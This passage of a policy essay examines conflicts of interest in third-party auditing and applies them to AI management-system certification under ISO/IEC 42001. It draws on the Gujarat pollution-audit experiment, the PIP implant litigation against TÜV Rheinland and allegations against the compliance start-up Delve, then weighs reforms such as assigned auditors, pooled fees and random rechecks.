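Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system. For dust in boiler smoke, those plants' auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

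The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It didn't end them, since auditors still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with only 14% for the colleges.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors, and accrediting auditors as competent wouldn't have fixed the problem.

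The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extreme readings under the old system account for part of this drop, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its power only when pollution was far above the limit, so plants slightly over it risked little from an honest report.

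The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors. Plants still pay for their audits, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the price.

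### What the conflict-of-interest rules forbid

NABCB's checklist sets out the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the stricter ones in ISO/IEC 42006:

- **Consulting.** A certifier can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It can't act as a client's external data protection officer either.
- **Internal audits.** A certifier can't carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments".
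- **Training.** A certifier may teach public courses using generic material. This permission doesn't cover in-house training for a client.
- **Earlier advice.** If a consultancy related to the certifier has advised a company, the certifier should normally wait two years before certifying it. An individual auditor who has advised a company should wait as long before auditing it.
- **Marketing.** A certifier can't suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant, and must act if a consultant makes such a claim about the certifier.

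ISO/IEC 17021-1 also recommends a two-year gap after internal audits, but ISO/IEC 42006 mentions no time limit in its own ban. European Accreditation (2025), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, has ruled that the gap doesn't excuse a freelance auditor who performs internal audits for a client under the equivalent security standard. An accreditation body might well read the AI standard the same way.

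Freelancers make these rules hard to enforce. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* concerns several certifiers that used contract auditors, most of whom also worked as consultants. Sales staff can have a conflict of interest too. European Accreditation says a salesperson who earns a payment only if a client passes can't take part in certifying that client.

These rules are sensible, because a consultant who designed a risk assessment is unlikely to fail it as its auditor. But under them the client still chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system.

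| Change in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None, because the client chooses its certifier and can switch |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | The client agrees and pays the fee, but ISO/IEC 42006 sets the number of auditor days |
| Rechecks of 20% of readings | The accreditation body watches a few audits and reads some files |
| Bonus for accuracy | None |

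The rule on auditor days improves on Gujarat's old system because certifiers can't compete by cutting an 8.5-day audit to two days, but they can still spend the 8.5 days asking easy questions. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI certifiers, so the share of their audits that miss or excuse serious failures is unknown. A regulator could estimate it by sending a second team, unannounced, to a random sample of certified companies.

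### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with an unauthorised silicone gel until regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body that had certified PIP.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says PIP showed its auditors extensive records for the approved gel and hid all evidence of the unapproved one. TÜV says its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. The French criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of fraud and treated TÜV as one of the victims.

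Civil courts have disagreed about whether TÜV should have noticed. In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, the court also said that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left liability to national law.

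In January 2021 the Versailles Court of Appeal found that TÜV had not breached its duty of care (*TÜV Rheinland's Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*). Four weeks later, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents didn't show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

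DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges in Aix thought TÜV should have seen an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, which takes 3 tonnes of gel. If it bought only 1 tonne from the authorised supplier, the other 2 tonnes came from somewhere else.

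France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled on several of these appeals in May 2023. TÜV emphasises that the court quashed the appeal judgments in whole or in part and sent the case to the Lyon Court of Appeal. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the same rulings definitively confirmed TÜV's liability, and quoted the judges as saying that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. Both accounts can be true, because a court can uphold part of a judgment and quash another part.

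In 2024 the Cour de cassation held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up on suspicious facts (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

Certification failed at the evidence-gathering stage, because the auditors relied on records that PIP had prepared for them. This doesn't show that PIP's fees influenced them, since an honest auditor can make the same mistake.

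An AI auditor can make a check like the gel calculation. If the X-ray firm says it trained version 3.2 on 200,000 images from hospitals that gave permission, the auditor can count the images in the training program's log. If the log lists 600,000 different images, the firm has to explain where the other 400,000 came from.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that uses AI agents to collect evidence and write reports for security compliance. It promised to finish in days work that normally takes weeks or months. In January 2026, it told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers.

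In spring 2026 an anonymous writer claiming to be a former client accused Delve of fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports allegations that Delve produced fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were fronts for dubious foreign certification firms. The accusations covered ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a company's security controls.

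Delve's founders denied all this and called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Losing an accelerator's support doesn't prove fraud, and The Tech's April 2026 article doesn't report any finding against Delve by a court or regulator.

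If the allegations are true, the evidence was false and the auditors approved it anyway. The arrangement would also have worsened the usual conflict of interest, because an auditor who fails a client normally risks losing only that client, while one who depends on a compliance platform for referrals could lose hundreds. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally responsible for the consequences.

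No court or regulator appears to have found an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fraudulent. This is only mildly reassuring, because the certificates are new and outsiders rarely see the audit reports. In the closest AI case, state officials questioned the independence of some bias auditors working under New York City's hiring law.

### Signs of a weak certificate

None of the signs below proves that a certificate is worthless, but each is a reason to ask questions.

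| Sign | Why it matters | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The scope leaves out the team that trains the model | The auditors may never have looked at the riskiest work | The company uses another developer's model |
| The issuer has no accreditation for this standard | No accreditation body has checked its competence | The type of test is too new for accreditation |
| The issuer, or a related company, also advised the client | The auditor may be judging a colleague's work | The advice ended more than two years earlier |
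| The issuer doesn't publish its criteria | Nobody can tell what the client had to do to pass | The criteria are in a standard that anyone can buy |
| The audit was very short | A producer with 30 people in scope should get about 8.5 auditor days | The scope covers only a small team |
| A consultant guarantees a certificate by a certain date | The result shouldn't be known before the audit | The consultant meant only the date of the audit |
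| Nearly all the issuer's clients score just above the pass mark | False reports in Gujarat followed this pattern | Developers improve a product until it passes, then stop |

To check for the last sign, a buyer or regulator can retest a few of the products. In Gujarat, only the rechecks ruled out the possibility that plants were cleaning up just enough to meet the limit.

### How to make auditors less dependent on their clients

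A milder reform than Gujarat's is to make companies change auditors every few years. Three former heads of the US financial regulator, the SEC, supported this for auditors of company accounts, but the 2002 reform left it out. Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, and auditors still filed false reports. A certifier that expects to lose a client in three years still has reason to keep it until then, and to be known among other companies as easy to deal with.

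**Assigned auditors.** A regulator could instead choose each company's certifier at random from those qualified to audit its type of AI. A new auditor may need time to understand a complicated company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year in such cases. The three-year life of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be a natural period.

A harder objection to assigning auditors at random is that only a few certifiers may be able to audit the developer of a leading model. Even with just three firms to choose from, random assignment stops the developer from dismissing a strict one. Under a voluntary standard, though, a company that dislikes its auditor can give up the certificate or find an easier scheme, so assignment makes most sense where a law requires certification. The EU, for example, could assign notified bodies under the AI Act instead of letting most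 providers choose their own.

Each client could pay a standard charge into a pooled fund that pays the certifiers. At £1,200 a day, the X-ray firm's 8.5-day audit would cost £10,200 whichever certifier did it and whatever it found. One objection is that a fixed price gives certifiers no reason to do good work, and that they will skip some of it if the price is too low. Gujarat addressed this by basing the fee on the real cost plus a small margin, then paying more for accuracy.

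A weaker alternative is payment in advance, which New York's attorney general negotiated with credit rating agencies in 2008. A client that has already paid can't withhold the fee if the auditor fails it, but it can still hire a different auditor next time.

Rechecks make both of these reforms more effective. Without them, an auditor could collect the fixed fee without doing the work, or accept a bribe. If a second team rechecks a random 20% of audits and a certifier wrongly passes ten companies, there is an 89% chance that the team will visit at least one of them.

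Judgements about a risk assessment are harder to recheck than pollution readings, though, so the second team should focus on facts, such as whether change 207 was approved or how many collapsed lungs version 3.2 finds in a fixed set of images. Rechecks also cost money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that Gujarat's whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

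If people harmed by a certified product could sue the certifier, a careless audit would cost the certifier more than a lost client. Certifiers might respond by raising their prices or refusing risky clients, including those that most need an audit. This remedy is also slow. In the PIP litigation, French courts were still ruling on the certifier's duties 14 years after the fraud came to light.

The first problem would be smaller if certifiers were liable only for overlooking what a careful auditor would have noticed, such as the missing gel, and not for well-hidden fraud. The liability insurance that certifiers must already have covers only their own failures in certification, not defects in the client's AI.

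Publishing audit reports would let customers and rival auditors spot careless work. Companies reasonably object that a full report could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. A summary could leave those out and still give the scope, the number of auditor days, the number of records sampled, each nonconformity and any material the client withheld. Publication would have to be compulsory and include failed audits.

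Another Indian state, Maharashtra, publishes star ratings of factories based on government tests of their emissions. J-PAL reports that a public rating made a factory more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator in a pilot. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the factories polluted less.

**Re-audits after incidents.** Certifiers can already make short-notice visits after a complaint. A stricter rule would require a re-audit after any serious incident, such as the X-ray software missing several collapsed lungs in a week at one hospital. This would give the company a reason to hide incidents, so hospitals and regulators should be able to report them directly to the certifier.

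The original auditors also have a reason to conclude that they missed nothing, so a different certifier should do the re-audit. To keep the cost down, the new certifier could start with the incident and examine only the parts of the management system that should have prevented it. A re-audit comes too late for the first people harmed, and it can't replace routine checks for systems whose first serious failure could be a disaster.
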